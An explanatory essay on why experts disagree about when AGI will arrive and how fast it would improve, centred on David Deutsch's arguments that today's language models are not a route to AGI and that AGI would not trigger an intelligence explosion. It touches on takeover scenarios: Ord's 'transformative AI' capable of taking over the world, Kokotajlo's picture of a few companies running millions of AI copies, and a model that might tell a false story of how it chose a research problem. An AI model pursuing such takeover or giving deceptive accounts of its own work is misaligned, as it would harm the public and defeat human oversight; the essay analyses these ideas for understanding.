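# Expert disagreement about a near-term AGI takeoff, and David Deutsch's case for doubt

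## What the experts disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match people at every kind of intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within about three years. Surveyed experts typically expect it around the middle of the century. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who laid much of the groundwork for quantum computing, sees no sign of AGI in today's systems.

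Experts disagree about at least four questions: when AGI will arrive, whether the present methods of building AI lead to it, how fast AI would improve afterwards, and how dangerous that would be. People usually present the disagreement as being only about the first. A person's answer to one question is a poor guide to their answers to the rest.

### What would count as AGI

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's founding charter has one of the looser ones. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of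 it makes "most". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an October 2026 profile in Mint, he describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding test. An AI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outclassed nearly all programmers, mathematicians and tax lawyers would still fail if it were a mediocre negotiator, so the date when AI passes depends on the hardest occupation.

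*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 on that test, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Early in 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus forecast about 2033 on questions that set a lower bar, according to Sarma and colleagues. We can't attribute the whole 17-year gap to the difference in definition, because different people answered. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a cleaner comparison, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment as well as ability.

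Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defines as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific and technological progress. This is arguably a higher bar than the institute's, yet his median forecast is 2038, twelve years earlier than the median of the institute's experts, so he and they must also disagree about what will happen.

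### How language models learn, and what scaling means

The argument centres on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and adjusts them all slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. For these problems they use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process in which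 the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, names three inputs to the process: data, algorithms and compute, meaning the chips and the calculation they perform. Scaling means increasing the compute, usually with more data and more parameters, without changing the basic method. Researchers have found that the model's average prediction error, its loss, then falls along a fairly regular curve, roughly L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. If b were 0.05, each doubling of compute would cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and a ten-thousandfold increase would cut it by about 37 per cent. Steady progress of this kind therefore needs enormous growth in compute.

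The compute used to train leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this increase with the step from GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph on topic, to GPT-4. The supply of good human-written text is harder to increase. One estimate is that developers will exhaust the public stock between 2026 and 2032, and nobody yet knows how well machine-generated text can replace it.

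The curve describes prediction error, but it does not show how low that error must go before a model can do a scientist's job, or whether any level would suffice. People who expect AGI soon tend to think the current method will get there with more compute and modest improvements. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the same approach, disputed that it was AGI (*AGI has arrived*, Expansión, September 2026). Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, takes a milder view. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, he said he expected a decade of work on the faults of AI agents, which are programs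 that carry out tasks on their own.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers have measured its speed on scales that hardly overlap. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months to years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic measure, by which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. In current usage "fast" generally means months or a few years, which Bostrom would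 have called moderate.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. This could happen because AI research is itself intellectual work. Training a model takes far more compute than running one, so a company that had trained a competent artificial researcher could run many copies of it at once. If these copies took twelve months to develop the first new generation of AI, six months for the next, three for the one after that, and so on, all the generations after the first would fit into one further year.

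The intervals between AI generations might not shrink. If the problems get harder faster than the extra help speeds up the work, the intervals lengthen and progress levels off. Copies of a researcher can also think up better algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories, so Hastings-Woodhouse argues that whether an explosion is possible depends on how far algorithms could improve with compute and data held fixed. AI might also double the pace of research but accelerate it no further, which would matter enormously without being an explosion.

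This makes it easy to read too much into some recent statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He is claiming that the loop has begun, which could be true whether it later speeds up or fades. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research brings very rapid progress, track the length of task AI can complete. With Brendan Halstead, they estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Turning that estimate into a date for AGI requires a further assumption about how long a task AGI would have to complete.

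### Short timelines with slow takeoffs, and other combinations

Hassabis told Mint that he expects AGI in two to three years, having said three to five earlier in 2026. But he expects the changes that follow to take years. In a conversation at Stanford in June (McDowell, 2026), he suggested that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, the change would take about a decade. He was describing society, and capabilities inside a laboratory could advance faster than their effects outside it. Sarma and colleagues point out that some people find this the most worrying case, because outsiders would see little of the change until the developer chose to release something.

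Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI research as a field in the 2000s, expects AGI soon even though he thinks modern AI lacks something important. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, he predicts AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it. He is nonetheless optimistic about the outcome of such a fast takeoff.

Ord is nearly his opposite. He thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, partly because even a temporary burst of progress could take AI past the stage at which smaller accidents would have prompted regulation. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. When Mounk asked him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why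 AI Won’t Kill Us All* about the risk that AI wipes out humanity, he ranked it with the risk that aliens land tomorrow.

Someone can just as coherently expect AGI to be far off and its takeoff to be fast. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, that once a machine can design better machines than people can, its successors will follow quickly. The argument is conditional, so someone who expects the first such machine in 2090 can accept every step.

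### Where people stand

| Who | Date of statement | What the statement covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields | One to two years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Already starting |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, as the full range of human cognition | Two to three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Length of task that AI can complete | Doubles every 4 to 4.5 months |
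| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June 2026 | AGI, on the 90th-percentile test | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Fixing the faults of AI agents | About a decade |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Language models as a route to human-level AI | Not a viable path |
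| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI | It is not |
| David Deutsch | Undated | AGI | No date; sees no sign of it |

Amodei's January forecast, which Sarma and colleagues record, will be the first that can be checked, because its window runs from January 2027 to January 2028. LeCun's 2024 estimate, from the same review, shows that someone can reject language models as a route to AGI without expecting AGI to be very distant.

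The medians also don't show how unsure some of these people are. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. That range covers a good part of the table, including the institute's 2050, which is well inside it, and Hassabis's estimate, which is at its near end.

### Who counts as an expert

AGI has never arrived before, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Hastings-Woodhouse says it is not even clear what would qualify someone to do so. The views of five groups deserve some weight, and each group knows different things.

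The people who build the leading models see unreleased systems and their companies' internal records of how much work AI does. They also raise money based on their predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing the most are often those with the boldest timelines, so their spending and forecasts reinforce each other and cannot count as independent evidence. Academic researchers have less at stake in any one company's success and know the methods and their typical failures well, but they usually see the newest systems later. Improving an algorithm also takes different skills from judging when a whole field will reach a goal.

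Professional forecasters have a tested record of prediction, but mainly on questions that resolve within a few years and have a clear answer, and their skill may not carry over to an event without precedent. Economists study what happens after an invention works. In the United States, gains across whole sectors appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Economists who have such cases in mind tend to forecast effects on output and jobs, while computer scientists forecast when an ability will first appear. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

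Philosophers have no special insight into next year's models, but they can ask whether a measurement concerns the right thing. More data from the same measurement would not answer a good objection of that kind. Deutsch's doubts are about what is being measured. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software, because thinking is first of all a matter of choosing what to think about. But when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

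## Deutsch's argument that today's AI is not a step towards AGI

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, and he sees no evidence that anyone has started to build it. Both views come from one argument, which he has made in essays and interviews since at least 2012:

1. A computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, brains included, so some possible program is an AGI.
2. People are generally intelligent because they create explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of why things are as they are.
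3. They do this by conjecture and criticism: they guess at explanations and then look for faults in the guesses. They don't derive explanations from data.
4. Nobody has a theory of how the guessing works.
5. Nobody therefore knows how to write the program, and better AI of the present kind is not progress towards it.

Someone can accept the first four claims and still reject the fifth, because people sometimes build things that they don't understand.

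### Why AGI must be possible

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given the right program. In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea from computing machines to physical objects in general. He explains the reasoning to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. A laptop is a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. A universal Turing machine can compute the same functions as a universal quantum computer, and Deutsch proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. Brains are physical objects, so some program would do what they do.

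Pinker replied that no company will reach AGI just by building a universal machine. Deutsch agreed. The machine can run a program for speaking any language, but he thinks the real difficulty is creating the knowledge that goes into the program.

Deutsch's first claim needs only the assumption that brains understand things by physical means, and everyone who gives a date for AGI already believes that a machine can understand things too. A reader in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that he could work through an enormous calculation with a limitless notebook and still not understand the result. That is a reasonable objection to treating universality as a guarantee of understanding, but Deutsch's first claim doesn't depend on such a guarantee.

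### Guessing at explanations

Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* starts with imitation. Suppose one early human watches another cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To copy the technique, the watcher has to work out what the groove and the kindling are for. The movements alone don't reveal that, so the watcher must guess and then correct the guess. Deutsch adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge grows through guessing and correction. He concludes that any thinking thing, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.

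He contrasts this with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies the earlier probability of a hypothesis H by how likely the evidence E would be if H were true, then divides by how likely E was overall: P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose the watcher thinks the groove is equally likely to be a decoration or part of a weapon, and then the kindling appears. If decorators gather kindling 2 per cent of the time and weapon-makers 1 per cent, the rule moves the odds to two to one in favour of decoration. The calculation is correct, but the watcher is now more confident of a wrong answer, because fire was not among the hypotheses. Deutsch says updating can choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, but it can't produce a new one.

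Deutsch argues similarly against induction, the inference from past instances to future ones. In "Creative blocks", his 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he recalls seeing thousands of dates that all began with 19, and not being surprised when one began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. A program that only extended the pattern would have predicted another 19.

A Bayesian can answer by putting every hypothesis on the list. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff did roughly this in the 1960s. He gave a starting probability to every computer program that might have produced the observations, and shorter programs got higher probabilities. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, so a real machine has to choose a few hypotheses to examine, which is the problem of conjecture again. A commenter in an online discussion of *Creative blocks* argues that creativity must therefore be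 some form of search, which past experience makes more efficient. Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search "in the broadest sense" but denies that it has a predetermined objective.

He seems right that updating alone doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. It's less clear that this counts against language models. Their training rewards successful prediction, which looks a lot like induction, but knowing how a network learned isn't enough to know what it does afterwards. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If that's right, training has put explanations into machines without any programmer writing them. Deutsch could answer that the explanations came from the people who wrote the training text. An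 explanation that nobody had written down would be better evidence, so the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 bear on his argument.

### Why he calls AI the opposite of AGI

*Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk Deutsch gave in Cambridge, reports his claim that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. His main example is chess. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree that is far too big to search completely. The program must find a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Turing's first design of 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to the branches likely to reach that goal.

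An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also choose not to. It might decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a different game. A chess engine can't consider any of this, and Deutsch says that this disability is how it plays chess. Introductory books used to describe the computer as a TOM, a "Totally Obedient Moron", but he wants a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

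The example fits older chess programs better than later ones. In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Deutsch that DeepMind's AlphaZero had started as an almost blank neural network. Its programmers had not specified which moves deserved attention. Deutsch's 2019 wording still covers AlphaZero, because he included programs that learn to confine their own attention, and AlphaZero's goal of winning never changed. He told Patel that such methods might work in chess but not in the economy, where most of the value comes from new ideas. He said that no AI short of an AGI could have had the idea that people would want a smartphone.

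Language models fit the description less well. As developers trained them on larger and more varied collections of text, a single model became able to translate, write code and discuss chess, so its range grew along with its ability. Later training, in which developers reward some answers over others, does narrow that range. Deutsch's description looks wrong for these models if "opposite" refers to the range of things a program can consider, but it still fits if "opposite" refers to a program whose objective someone else has chosen.

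### Why he rejects training towards a target

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch says that anyone who wants to create an AGI will have to give up the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, because nobody can specify in advance what a good new explanation will look like. He gave Walker and Pinker the example of someone in 1900 who wants to produce plentiful electricity by 2000. An important part of the answer lay in the uranium atom, whose properties scientists had hardly explored. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

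He also thinks that test results are a poor guide to progress. In Turing's test, a judge converses with a hidden program and tries to tell whether it is a person. Developers could train a program to keep judges unsure for longer, but Deutsch sees no reason to believe that this would bring it closer to being a person. He considers a test for disobedience paradoxical, because taking a compulsory test is an act of obedience. He believes that a stream of external rewards and punishments would poison an AGI's creativity, as it does a child's.

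Pinker objected that a machine's knowledge and its goals are separate. Its makers could let it think about uranium, or anything else, while fixing its goal as producing electricity. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicting goals, such as pursuing steam or solar power, and so must have values that it can change. This shows that its intermediate goals have to change, but not that its final goal does, because an engineer can abandon steam for uranium and still aim to produce electricity.

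Deutsch's other reply was that he wouldn't call an obedient machine general. That risks making the dispute about words. Suppose a machine produced new physics on request and never wanted to do anything else. Deutsch wouldn't call it AGI, but it would transform science and meet some of the looser definitions that forecasters use. His argument bears on their dates only if creativity and obedience in fact exclude each other, so that no such machine can exist. As evidence, he says that prehistoric societies suppressed every departure from custom for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing. But those societies were suppressing people who had, or could have had, aims of their own. A machine that never had such aims might not lose its creativity in the same way.

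### From "Creative blocks" to language models

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI research had "made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence", as quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The poster disagreed, and cited probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Deutsch would call these progress in AI, which he distinguishes from progress in AGI. He blamed the failure on philosophy more than on engineering. In a passage quoted in another LessWrong thread on *Creative blocks*, he argued that researchers had not recognised that what sets human brains apart is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" of a computer program.

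The 2019 essay added the argument about obedience. Language models were in wide use by the time of Sana's undated interview *The beginning of infinity*, and Deutsch was enthusiastic about them. He says he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help, and he expects AI to speed up progress as printing and the internet did. He thinks language models are going in "a great direction", but almost the opposite of the one that leads to AGI.

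So Deutsch's opinion of AGI research hardly changed while AI changed enormously. That could mean that he was right about what was missing, or that he would never count any achievement as progress towards AGI. On the blog Sweetly Rational, *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* similarly accuses Hall, who defends Deutsch's ideas, of retreating to unfalsifiable claims.

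Deutsch does say what would change his mind. When Sana's hosts asked what a sign of AGI would be, he said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is and why people had misunderstood it, not something in the machine. Any program with the property that the theory described would be an AGI. This is a demanding standard, because it rules out engineers building an AGI before anyone has the theory. Engineers ran steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory in 1824. But they could measure how much water an engine pumped, and Deutsch denies that creativity has any comparable measure.

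### The exchange with Sam Altman

Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes an event at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters on 24 September 2025. Mathias Döpfner asked Altman on stage about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford. Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not just repeating or remixing it.

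Altman then asked Deutsch to suppose that GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity (the long-sought theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics) and could tell the story of how it did so, but that the result "still just looked like a language model output", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. He asked whether that would be enough. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch as answering, "I think it would, yes."

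Deutsch thereby conceded that a machine's behaviour could convince him, even if it looked like a language model. He didn't say that GPT-8 would do so, or that present models are on the way to it. He had already written in 2019 that he shared Turing's supposition that we would know an AGI when we saw one. He thinks people could recognise a finished AGI, but that this ability won't help them build one. In his response to Altman's test, as quoted by The Decoder, he stressed the story more than the physics.

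Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other things. Deutsch can reply that the ability to create explanations is general, wherever it first appears. A harder problem for him is that a model could write a convincing story about how it chose the problem without having made that choice, because language models train on many scientists' accounts of choosing theirs. Researchers would need a record of the work, or evidence from inside the network, to check whether the story was true.

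### The objection from evolution

Evolution produced creative minds without a theory of creativity, so the lack of a theory doesn't by itself show that today's methods won't produce a creative mind.

Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting, and asks whether researchers could repeat it with a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He rejects the idea on moral grounds, but doesn't say it couldn't succeed. If the experiment did succeed, he says, it would be "the most immoral in history", because nobody knows how to reach that outcome without causing vast suffering.

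Patel asked Deutsch why researchers couldn't stop the simulation once a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch answered that there would be no clear moment to stop. He thinks creativity first evolved to help people absorb complicated customs from their elders, so many generations of real thinkers in the simulation would spend all their creativity on that, and suffer, before doing anything an observer would notice.

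Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, is also blind, in that nobody has to understand the resulting program. The Deep Dish's author claimed that AGI will need a very different kind of algorithm from a language model's. A reader quoted in the blog's *AI doom highlights* responds that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning will select for creativity and agency.

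Natural selection has a fixed criterion, the spread of genes, yet it produced people who have aims of their own and use contraception. This counts against an argument Deutsch's defenders might make, that AI training can't produce a creative mind because it optimizes for a fixed score.

Deutsch's account of human origins makes the two processes look even more alike. He says the benefits of preserving culture drove the evolution of creativity, because nobody can imitate new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. Language models spend most of their training learning to reproduce human writing, which is also complex behaviour. By the same reasoning, this training should favour understanding.

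Deutsch's possible answer is that people need far fewer examples than models do. One of Sana's hosts suggested that a person who understands the purpose of a behaviour can learn it from a few instances, and Deutsch agreed. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. With trillions of words available, a model may be able to match what people do without understanding why they do it. The amount of data that AI needs to learn something new is therefore a useful crux, because Deutsch's side would lose its best answer here if models came to learn as much from a few examples as people do.

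Evolution could also redesign the brain and the way it learns, whereas gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a design that people have chosen. We don't know how much redesign was necessary. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues, while admitting to being unsure, that the few million years separating chimpanzees from humans were too short for evolution to invent a new kind of intelligence, and that human brains have no obviously new part. If so, the main change may have been size, which would encourage people who expect scaling to work. Deutsch accepts part of the premise, since he told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons. But he would attribute the difference to the program, and a few million years could have been enough for a small but crucial change to a program.

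### Whether creativity comes in degrees

Patel also replied to Deutsch in writing. *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (January 2022) disputes the idea that people are universal explainers, Deutsch's term for minds that can create any explanation that any other mind can. Patel argues that this can't be right because it fails to explain why some animals are clever and some people are not. This matters for AI because if creativity comes in degrees, a machine could acquire a little and then more. Today's systems could be extremely capable and still have no creativity if it is something a mind either has or lacks.

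In the interview, Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do so, and that seems to have made a conjecture and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees it has never seen before, and that another wolf in the same circumstances would run the same program and do the same thing.

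Repeatability can't distinguish instinct from creativity, though. Deutsch allows in his 2019 essay that an AGI could be deterministic, and identical copies of such an AGI would also act alike in identical circumstances. His other test is storytelling, which he says animals can't do and considers the same sort of activity as forming explanations. Language models produce stories, so he would have to say what those stories lack.

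Patel cited a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn it if their culture and interests were different. Patel then raised identical twins who grew up in different families and whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might be responding to some unidentified trait that the twins share.

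That explanation isn't convincing, but his main claim doesn't depend on it. Two computers can differ greatly in speed and memory while both are universal, so even large inherited differences in test scores wouldn't contradict his claim. The cat is a bigger problem for his argument, because if it has a little creativity, then intermediate stages exist and AI could be at one of them.

### Far off, or only undated

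Deutsch's argument can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. If a missing theory is the only obstacle, someone could publish it next year or in 2200. Deutsch ended "Creative blocks" by granting that researchers might be only one idea away from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has had. Earlier in the essay, in a passage that *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes, he said that both those who thought AGI impossible and those who thought it imminent were mistaken. He also objects on principle to assigning probabilities to future discoveries.

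Some versions of the argument claim more than a gap in knowledge. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Deutsch described AGI as inevitable but "very hard". *AGI isn't close*, an essay that an admirer of Popper and Deutsch entered for a prize on the subject, turns the gap into a claim about timing in its title. This step assumes that theories of this kind take a long time to find. The obvious evidence is that researchers have looked for decades without success, but that infers future failures from past ones, which is the sort of reasoning that Deutsch rejects.

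If Deutsch's argument is sound, it mainly changes which evidence should move a forecast. AI systems could score higher on tests and complete longer tasks without bringing AGI any closer, but someone who agreed with him could still expect AGI within five years if there were a promising new theory of creativity. However, if training can produce creativity by accident, as evolution did, AGI could arrive before such a theory. It might also be hard to notice. By Deutsch's account, the first creative humans produced almost nothing new for hundreds of thousands of years, so an observer would have seen little sign of their general intelligence.

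## Deutsch's argument that AGI would not bring an explosion

Even if somebody finds the missing theory and builds an AGI, Deutsch doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks an AGI would be a person, and that adding artificial people to the world would be good in the same way as adding human ones. In an interview that Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast* released in September 2025, he said he saw no reason why having AGIs around would be better than having humans around. The world already has billions of humans, and most of their creativity goes to waste.

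Deutsch gives five reasons for expecting no explosion. People can already understand anything an AGI could. They can use the same fast hardware. Every copy of an AGI needs a computer, which someone has to pay for. Identical copies add little to the value of the original. And some work, such as collecting data from a satellite, takes years however fast anyone thinks. He also draws a historical argument from the long stasis of prehistory.

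### What people can understand, and how quickly

Deutsch rejects the worry that an AGI's thoughts would be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ant's. He told Patel that brains are universal computers and people are universal explainers, so with enough time and memory no explanation is out of their reach.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something deeper than quantum mechanics that is beyond human brains, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that any special hardware they had for this would still be a computer, so engineers could in principle build a device that computed the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

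If Deutsch is right, no AGI will ever have ideas that people are inherently unable to follow. But two minds that can understand the same ideas may still work at very different speeds. One of Deutsch's examples shows the gap between what someone could do and what they can do now. Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and his brain is capable of learning it, but he will never want it enough to put in the work. If Hall had to negotiate a contract in Mandarin next week, his ability to learn it wouldn't help him.

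Deutsch's claim doesn't cover speed or memory. He told Patel that a brain couldn't solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, in the age of the universe. But an intelligence explosion is mostly a matter of speed. An AGI that did a century of ordinary research in a year would transform the world even if people were able to understand every step, and they might not have time to study many of them.

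### Whether people could keep up

If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, Deutsch told Patel, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast. He had already argued in his 2019 essay that it's a fallacy to consider AGIs uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

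Patel objected that nobody can expand the memory and speed of a human brain so easily, though he and Deutsch didn't pursue it at that point. The objection is strong, because a faster computer helps a mathematician finish her calculations sooner but doesn't speed up her own thinking. An AGI's thinking would itself run on the faster computer. To match it, she would need an implant that sped up her thoughts or a way to run her mind as software, and neither exists.

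Deutsch expects technology to close this gap eventually, and he suggests in the essay that digital immortality for humans might arrive before AGI does. If so, people and AGIs could start out roughly equal. If AGI arrives first, a lot depends on how long people take to catch up. AGIs that ran at ten times human speed would do thirty years of thinking during a three-year delay. Deutsch may well be right that the gap can be closed, but a company or an army could do a great deal with a temporary lead.

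### Paying for copies

In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with Naval Ravikant and Hall, Deutsch argues that AGIs couldn't be multiplied as freely as ordinary software. Microsoft can supply a billion copies of Word at almost no cost. But if an AGI copies itself on the same computer, each copy gets half the memory and half the processing time. If the copy runs on another computer, somebody has to buy that computer.

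Deutsch assumes that an AGI would own the machine it runs on, because a person who doesn't even own their body is a slave. An AGI that wanted a copy would therefore have to earn the price of a second machine and give it to the copy. He told Sana's hosts that this was like donating a kidney, which the donor can't ask for back. He expects AGIs to copy themselves rarely. He told Ravikant that having more people of this kind offered "huge potential for additional creativity", but that their numbers wouldn't explode.

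The obvious difficulty is that a company could build an AGI and treat it as property. Daniel Kokotajlo describes something like this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. In his scenario, one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, so about ten minds decide almost everything. The companies would already own the hardware, since the computers that trained an AGI could run many copies of it as soon as training finished.

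Deutsch says that treating AGIs as slaves would be a catastrophic mistake. That may be a good reason for companies not to do it, but it's weak evidence that they won't. The price of hardware wouldn't hold them back for long either, if each copy of an AGI earned more than its computer cost. Companies would then buy as many computers as chip factories could supply, and the limit on copies would be how fast anyone could build more factories.

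### Whether a second Deutsch would be worth having

Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked Deutsch whether a billion intelligences of his own calibre wouldn't be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch said that two might be an advantage. He cited the law of comparative advantage, which he takes to mean that people are more economically valuable the more they differ from one another. An exact clone would want the same job as the original, and a billion clones would all compete for it.

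Economists use comparative advantage to explain why people gain from dividing up work even when one of them is better at all of it. A lawyer may type twice as fast as her assistant, but if she's ten times better at law, both gain when she leaves him the typing. Two identical lawyers gain nothing by swapping tasks, but together they can see twice as many clients as one. Competition between them may lower their fees, which benefits clients at the lawyers' expense, so an extra copy's earnings are a poor measure of what it adds for everyone else.

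Copies also needn't stay identical. Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, suggested to Deutsch that two of him working in parallel would have achieved more than one. Deutsch replied that two lifetimes in succession would be better, and that parallel copies would do the same thing. But someone could assign one copy to chemistry and another to law, and after a year of study they would know different things. Deutsch himself attributes most differences in people's abilities to what they have learned and what interests them.

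Hellermark argued that copies could build on each other's ideas immediately, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly. If learning is guesswork, as Deutsch holds, nobody can put knowledge directly into a mind, which would limit what one copy could teach another. But a company could still train one copy in chemistry and then duplicate it, so the duplicates wouldn't have to learn chemistry themselves.

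Deutsch's theory of knowledge contains a better argument for his conclusion. If progress depends on criticism, a hundred thousand copies of the same critic are likely to miss many of the same mistakes. Even copies that had studied different subjects would still share the habits of mind they started with. They would therefore be less useful than a hundred thousand different people of equal ability, though still much more useful than one.

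### Work that copies can share, and work that has to wait

Deutsch agrees that faster hardware would speed up some research. He told Sana's hosts that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would do ten times as much thinking. But if an astronomer has to launch a satellite and wait three years for its data, faster hardware would not shorten the wait.

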